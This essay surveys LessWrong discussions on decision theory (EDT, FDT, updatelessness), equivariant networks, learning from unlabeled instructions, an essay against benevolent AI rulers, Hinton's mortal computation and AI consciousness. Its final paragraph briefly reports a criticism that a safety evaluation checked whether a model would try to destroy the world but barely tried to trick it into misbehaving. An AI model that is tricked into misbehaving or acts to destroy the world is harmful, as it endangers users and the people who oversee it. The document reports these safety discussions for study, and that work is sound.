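These replies answer most of the objection. Leaving the $1 gains $97.01 per game on average. If an anti-Omega turned up equally often and charged $98 to everyone who would leave the dollar, the best strategy would be to take it, and an FDT agent that knew this would do so. So FDT's advice depends on what else the agent thinks it might have met, as jacob_cannell said, but this doesn't make FDT worse than EDT on average. Half a year later, Tapatakt asked whether an anti-FDT situation is possible if predictors can foresee what agents do but not how they reason.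 It probably isn't, if the agent has the right probabilities. An agent that picks the best strategy overall can't do worse on average than one with a different strategy, unless somebody punishes it for its reasoning.

Near the end, Tapatakt suggested that an EDT agent able and willing to make such commitments visibly to predictors more or less becomes an FDT agent. jacob_cannell answered, "Yes. I think we are mostly in agreement then", but still thought it an open question whether the change benefits the agent, since an agent that adopts FDT's general commitment can't later withdraw it. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly presents the forum's decision theories as cooperation with one's past self, without changing their recommendations.

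The remaining disagreement is about what a decision theory is for. The post discussed in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* holds that decision theories say which decisions are sensible, and that the best disposition to have, or to program into an AI, is a separate question. One reply calls this "tendentious", a way of winning by definition. If the post is right, JBlack's averages show only that it is better to be the kind of agent that leaves the dollar. An evolutionary simulation can't settle this, because selection favors better average results over many encounters, and the dispute is over whether that is the right measure.

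### What causal graphs would have clarified

Apart from jacob_cannell's aside about CDT, nobody responded to the gears to ascension's request for thoughts on Topper's paper. The gears to ascension took some part in the argument, but later complained that the debate "seems to me to have ignored the paper I was sharing". They twice linked another paper, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), and suggested that jacob_cannell's theory would be clearer in its terms. They suspected that the theory was a mixture of CDT and EDT.

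In an ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision $D$ and the prediction to the player's utility $U$. A mechanised graph adds a variable for whatever governs each of these variables. The decision rule $\tilde{D}$ governs the decision and is the player's policy for what to do on each possible observation. It also influences the prediction, which explains why the decision and the prediction match although neither causes the other.

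Each theory then corresponds to a different calculation, where $Obs$ is what the agent has observed:

$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid D = d,\, Obs] \qquad \text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D = d),\, Obs] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$$

The $do$ means setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. CDT sets the decision, so the decision no longer carries any information about the rule or the prediction. EDT only conditions on the decision, so the decision can still be evidence about the rule and, through it, the prediction. FDT sets the rule, which affects both the decision and the prediction.

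In the formulas, FDT differs from EDT in two ways. It uses a "logical" notion of causation, in which changing what source code does changes what every copy of it does. It also ignores the agent's observations when choosing a rule, which is called updatelessness. Varying these separately gives six theories. The first three columns below are from MacDermott and colleagues. The last follows from Heighn's payoffs, except for the updateful FDT entry, which rests on MacDermott and colleagues' remark that this theory and EDT intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail.

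| Theory | Newcomb | Newcomb, both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Pay |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Refuse |
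| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |

JBlack's box works like the transparent Newcomb problem, so updatelessness makes the difference in both cases. Updateless EDT would leave the dollar just as FDT would, although commenters treated the problem as a contest between EDT and FDT. JBlack came close to identifying the role of updatelessness when they wrote that EDT compares actions while FDT compares strategies. But comparing strategies isn't enough, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. An agent that compares them after taking the observation into account will still take the dollar.

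jacob_cannell was, by their own formula, defending ordinary EDT with the option to commit earlier. MacDermott and colleagues agree that this option is valuable. With transparent boxes, it raises an EDT agent's expected winnings from about $11,000 to $990,010. But they add that an agent with no chance to commit can get the same result by doing what it would have wanted to commit to. This supports Tapatakt's side.

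Another part of their paper supports jacob_cannell. EDT needs only probabilities, which an agent can estimate by watching similar agents choose. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere, and nobody has a general method for learning this from observation or experiment. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. jacob_cannell's belief that an agent can manage with conditional probabilities is therefore better supported than their belief that ordinary EDT is best everywhere.

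### A later defence of EDT

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 post by Anthony DiGiovanni, is the one later post that LessWrong lists as mentioning the thread. It is mainly about anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist and find themselves where they are. But DiGiovanni also makes jacob_cannell's argument about commitment, more carefully than it was made in the thread.

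In one of its examples, scientists toss a coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. On Sunday they offer her a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening they offer another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Small extra sums make each bet look slightly favourable. On waking, Beauty may reasonably consider tails twice as likely as heads, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings. Under EDT, she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at both awakenings, so she would win $10 in total on tails. She takes both bets and loses about $5 however the coin lands.

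Critics take this sure loss as proof that her reasoning is faulty. DiGiovanni replied that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to rule out the combination. If she can't, she has to decide on waking, using the evidence she has then and not her point of view on Sunday. The post makes the same argument about XOR blackmail. Once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, it is logically impossible for the recipient to refuse to pay and then find no termites, but an EDT agent is free to commit to refusing before any letter comes. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, from March 2026, DiGiovanni objected more generally to using a verdict about what to do to justify a theory. That objection applies to Heighn's intuition that paying is pointless, but less to the table of payoffs.

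A commenter on the 2024 post raised a difficulty that also applies to jacob_cannell's near-agreement with Tapatakt. If agents that can modify themselves have good reason to become updateless, most agents will eventually be updateless, and it would be strange if almost nobody reasoned correctly. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, because those agents' predecessors would have bound them, which puts them in a different position from an agent whom nobody has bound.

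## Links on learning, values and minds

Decision theories assume an agent already has concepts and goals. Several other links in the series are about how a machine might acquire them, either from the structure of its data or from a person trying to teach it.

### Symmetry and shared concepts

In "Relevant to natural abstractions", the gears to ascension linked a talk by Tess Smidt of MIT on machine learning for molecules, crystals and proteins. A computer typically stores a molecule as a list of atoms with coordinates. Rotating the molecule changes the coordinates but not its physical properties, but an ordinary neural network treats the lists from before and after the rotation as unrelated inputs.

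An equivariant model treats them as the same object seen from two angles. If $x$ is the input, $f$ the model and $g$ a transformation such as a rotation, equivariance means

$$f(gx) = g f(x)$$

Suppose a model predicts the force on an atom at the origin as $f(x, y) = (x/2, y/2)$, where $(x, y)$ is the position of a second atom. When the second atom is at (2, 0), the predicted force is (1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, which moves the second atom to (0, 2). The model now predicts (0, 1), which is the old force after the same quarter turn.

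The model $f(x, y) = (x/2, 0)$ is faulty because it predicts no force for the turned pair. But it is right about every pair of atoms lying along the horizontal axis, so training data with only such pairs would never expose the fault. An ordinary network can learn this rule unless it sees pairs at many angles, while an equivariant network can't learn it from any data. This helps explain why, according to *Symmetry Considerations for Machine Learning Algorithms Operating on 3D Geometry*, equivariant networks do better with less training data.

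The same abstract calls these networks "symmetry-compilers", because they can learn only tasks that respect the symmetry. This follows from the definition. If a rotation leaves the input unchanged, so that $gx = x$, then $f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x)$, and the rotation must leave the output unchanged too. A quarter turn leaves a square unchanged but changes an oblong. An equivariant network therefore can't learn to stretch a square into an oblong, and its failure shows the researcher that the data omit something, in this case the direction of the stretch.

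The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different minds will settle on similar concepts. It also claims that, for most systems, a fairly short summary captures whatever matters from far away. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the idea, told Filan in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. The claim that evolution or training shapes a system's insides to match that structure is then a further, non-trivial one.

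*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* suggests describing a concept by its symmetries, meaning the changes that leave it the same concept. For example, someone who points to a flower wants an algorithm to keep recognising it after it moves, blooms, wilts or has all its molecules replaced.

This makes the post's title reasonable, but Smidt's networks are poor evidence that learners converge. Two equivariant networks handle rotation the same way because their designers built that in. Ordinary networks that became equivariant through training alone would be better evidence. Rotation is also unusually simple because we can write down exactly what it does to each coordinate, which nobody can do for wilting.

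### Learning a task from unexplained signals

The doctoral research on unlabeled instructions starts with the question of whether someone who knows neither chess nor French could learn chess from a teacher who speaks only French. The learner needs to know the game to work out what the words mean, but needs to know the words to work out the game. Engineers usually avoid this problem with a calibration phase, in which the machine learns what the signals mean using a task it already knows.

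The research removes that phase by assuming that the teacher has one goal in mind and uses each signal in the same way throughout. For each possible task, the machine works out what the signals would have to mean if that were the task.

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor of five numbered cells. Its teacher wants it in cell 1, 3 or 5, and makes one of two sounds, "ba" or "do", after each move. Each sound always means either "right" or "wrong", but the robot doesn't know which, or whether the two sounds differ in meaning.

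| Move | Sound | If the goal is cell 1 | If the goal is cell 3 | If the goal is cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | ba | wrong | right | right |
| 2 to 3 | ba | wrong | right | right |
| 3 to 4 | do | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 to 3 | ba | right | right | wrong |

If the goal were cell 1 or cell 5, "ba" would have meant both "right" and "wrong". Only cell 3 gives each sound a single meaning, so the robot learns the goal and the vocabulary together.

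The choice of moves matters. If the robot had gone on from cell 4 to cell 5, the teacher would have said "do" again, leaving cell 1 possible if both sounds meant "wrong" and cell 5 possible if both meant "right". The doctoral work therefore includes a planning method that accounts for the machine's remaining uncertainty.

Consistency can't settle every case. In this corridor, any move that is correct for cell 5 is wrong for cell 1, so a teacher who wants cell 5 and says "ba" for "correct" sounds the same as one who wants cell 1 and says "ba" for "wrong". Letting the robot stand still would distinguish the two, because standing still in the middle is wrong for both goals.

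Real signals, such as speech or brain activity, never repeat exactly. For each possible task, the machine labels all the recorded signals as that task would require and measures how well the labels fit the natural groupings in the signals. This also takes much less computation than testing every combination of task and vocabulary. With three tasks and twenty sounds that could each mean "right" or "wrong", there are more than three million combinations, but only three tasks to score. The researcher tested the approach on a robot that people taught by speech and on brain-computer interfaces with real subjects.

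A related robotics paper, *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), addresses an easier problem. Its system works out what the instructions mean while learning the task, but it also receives a predefined reward and a person's evaluations, which provide other evidence of what the task is.

The gears to ascension wrote that they had not tried to understand the work in depth. They offered to schedule a time to go through it with anyone who thought they should, but nobody replied.

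### An essay against benevolent AI

A robot can recover a teacher's goal in this way only if the teacher has a stable one. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Miya Perry (2023), a psychology researcher and executive coach, doubts that human values are stable. Perry argues that people's preferences depend on their surroundings, and that the values they can put into words are late products of experience, culture and trauma. In one example, a traumatised person pursues an abusive relationship without realising it. Asked about their values, they could describe wanting to feel safe, loved and protected, but pursuing those "values" would eventually harm them.

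Perry concludes that making AI benevolent, or aligning it with human values, is a badly posed problem. It assumes that someone can write down a final answer about what people want, and it hands future moral decisions to the machine. Perry thinks the wish for such an answer comes from a fear that people are too stupid, evil or insane to decide for themselves. Projects based on that fear will reduce human agency even if nobody builds a godlike AI. Perry sees this happening already in small ways, as when a driver waits behind a self-driving car too cautious to turn right at a red light.

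The essay's alternative is a chatbot diary. Jimmy comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to name the feeling, recall five or six other times he felt it and look for what they have in common. Eventually he recognises "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought and can question it. The chatbot doesn't need a theory of human values because it gives no advice.

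The gears to ascension read the essay, despite its title, as a good account of how a benevolent AI should work. They added "[ie, Ruler]" to the title, which limited the objection to AI that governs people. They also pasted in a thirty-point summary by Claude 2, Anthropic's AI model.

Viliam wrote the longest of the eleven comments. They agreed that people understand values poorly, but said that this was why alignment researchers had started early. They added that declining to build AI agents would not help much, because people were already running GPT models in loops and telling them to make plans. Viliam was right about that, and agents are now an ordinary way to use AI. They liked the idea of an AI therapist, but expected its owner to exploit it. For example, a therapist sponsored by Microsoft might tell users that Linux is a waste of time. This worry applies to Perry's design, because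 the essay admits that the chatbot's trainers will influence it significantly, and users may not notice that influence while the chatbot is helping them form new concepts.

mako yass argued that a truly benevolent ruler would immediately hand its power on, creating a world in which people had much more agency. The gears to ascension answered that if so, most attempts to build one would probably miss and produce a ruler that wasn't benevolent, so it would be better never to design a ruler. mako yass then asked whether anyone would really try to give an AI the character of a dictator. The poster's astonished "yes?!" became the highest-scoring comment in the thread.

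gilch defended central control. Without coordination as strong as a ruler could provide, they said, humanity would fall to "Moloch", the forum's name for destructive competition that nobody wants, or to the next "Black Marble", an invention that wrecks civilisation by default. The gears to ascension replied that plans which begin by centralising power can't durably guarantee the agency of people far from the centre. They hoped for an AI that offers everyone a copy of itself, is open to audit and lets people link up in networks that reinforce cooperation. This answers the worry about competition better than the one about inventions, since it takes only one group outside the network to build a catastrophic one.

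### Hardware whose knowledge dies with it

Giving everyone a copy of an AI is easy only if its knowledge can move between machines, which would be hard with some kinds of computer. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but in return the same model runs identically on different machines. The model is "immortal" because it survives the loss of any one machine. A computer that learns could give this up and use very low-power analog circuits, exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. What it has learned is then "mortal", because it is lost when the hardware fails.

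A hypothetical device with two weights shows why copying the weights fails. It multiplies two inputs by the weights, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Manufacturing flaws make its first circuit 20% too strong and its second 20% too weak. Nobody has measured these flaws, but training corrects for them and arrives at weights of 0.5 and −0.75, which act as 0.6 and −0.6. For the inputs 1.2 and 1, the total is 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12, so the device answers "yes".

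On a second device, whose first circuit is 10% too weak and whose second is 10% too strong, the same settings act as 0.45 and −0.825. The total for the same inputs is then 0.54 − 0.825 = −0.285, and the answer changes to "no" because the settings work only in combination with the first device's flaws.

Training such a device requires an algorithm that works without a description of the device's flaws. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error through the network and requires an accurate description of what each layer computed. The gears to ascension linked to Hinton's paper on an alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, which runs the network forwards on real and fake data. Each layer adjusts itself to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake data.

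Knowledge can still pass between devices by distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The second device would end up with settings of about 0.667 and −0.545, which make it behave like the first. A few examples are enough for two weights, but a large network needs a great many, and its imitation is rarely exact.

The gears to ascension found it amusing that Hinton dismissed uploading a human brain and then described a way to do it. In their view, a student that learned everything the teacher did, including its mistakes, would count as an upload. They also thought a scanner like those used to examine computer chips could recover more than distillation alone, with a second AI translating the scan for the new hardware. In the two-weight example, the scanner would measure the flaws as well as the settings, and copying would then take simple arithmetic. How mortal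 the hardware is therefore depends on how hard it is to take such measurements, which could be very hard with billions of circuits whose quirks interact.

Another commenter, nicky, doubted that anyone would want these machines unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because a model that anyone can copy is so useful. The gears to ascension largely agreed about the trade-off. They thought most of the saving would come from computing inside the memory, which avoids the costly wiring of today's parallel chips and doesn't require mortality. But they worried that this research could soon lead to machines that exceed human intelligence per watt, which they treated as a sign of when people might lose power to AI.

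### Consciousness in unfamiliar machines

In the same reply, the gears to ascension suggested that if two systems were joined closely enough while one distilled the other, they would operate as "one conscious entity". Nobody has a test that could check this. The most recent link in the series, posted in 2025, is to a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Birch on how to proceed without such a test.

In *AI Consciousness*, Birch (2025) describes two challenges. The first is that millions of people will soon believe their AI companions have human-like consciousness, because the systems imitate people and play roles, and nobody knows how to prevent this. The second is that AI might actually become conscious in a profoundly alien way, and current theories are too immature for us to tell whether it has. Efforts on one challenge can make the other worse. Telling users that a chatbot is only playing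 a part may suggest that conscious AI is impossible, while taking the possibility seriously may encourage people to believe their chatbot is conscious. Birch proposes working on both together, with one research programme to help users avoid unwarranted conclusions and another to develop better tests.

A reader of Birch's announcement objected that nobody knows enough to say that any machine consciousness would be radically unlike the human kind. The objection has some force, because Birch's claim is more confident than the uncertainty Birch stresses elsewhere would justify. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a detailed response, accepts that a manifesto gives up some rigour to reach more people.

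### Artificial life, study aids and links elsewhere

The call for papers on "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency" was meant to bring AI safety researchers to ALIFE 2023, held online and in Sapporo, Japan, that July. One of the session's three organisers was Simon McGregor, who later co-wrote the papers on formalising the intentional stance. The call invited work on topics from collective behaviour to how training pressures shape agents, and offered $500 for the best presentation. When a reader asked whether the conference was any good, a co-organiser recommended it and said they had planned to post the call on LessWrong themselves, but the gears to ascension had posted it first.

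*Controlling creations* (2023), a report from the conference's fifth day, includes a profile of Wentworth and warns that the AI community has often been too quick to see agency in impressive systems. It also notes that software is easy to copy and merge, so a single AI able to evolve could quickly become a large collective, which would be harder for Hinton's mortal machines.

The series includes two kinds of study aid, a reading guide and video lists. The reading guide uses Keshav's three passes through a paper: a quick skim, a careful read that skips the proofs and, for the few papers that deserve it, an attempt to reconstruct the whole argument. The gears to ascension made the first video list, *A bunch of videos for intuition building*, from the clips they most often sent to people, and offered to let others edit the playlist. The comments on it are mostly about Michael Levin, a biologist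 who studies how cells use electrical signals to build body shapes. One commenter described the two extreme views, that electricity is irrelevant to how bodies form and that it is the dominant factor. A reply took a middle position, that fast electrical signals work alongside slower or more precise chemical ones.

Few links that are clearly about multi-agent learning or interpretability turn up outside the series. The gears to ascension's post *thought* (5 September 2018) is about LessWrong itself and blames a lack of short-form writing for problems with the site's "epistemic health". On the Alignment Forum, in *All of the gears to ascension's Comments + Replies*, they discussed what reinforcement learning trains a model to want and criticised a safety evaluation as shallow. They said the evaluators checked whether a model would try to destroy the world on its own but barely tried to trick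 it into misbehaving. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people at OpenAI understood very well that tens of millions of users would test a model harder than any in-house team could.
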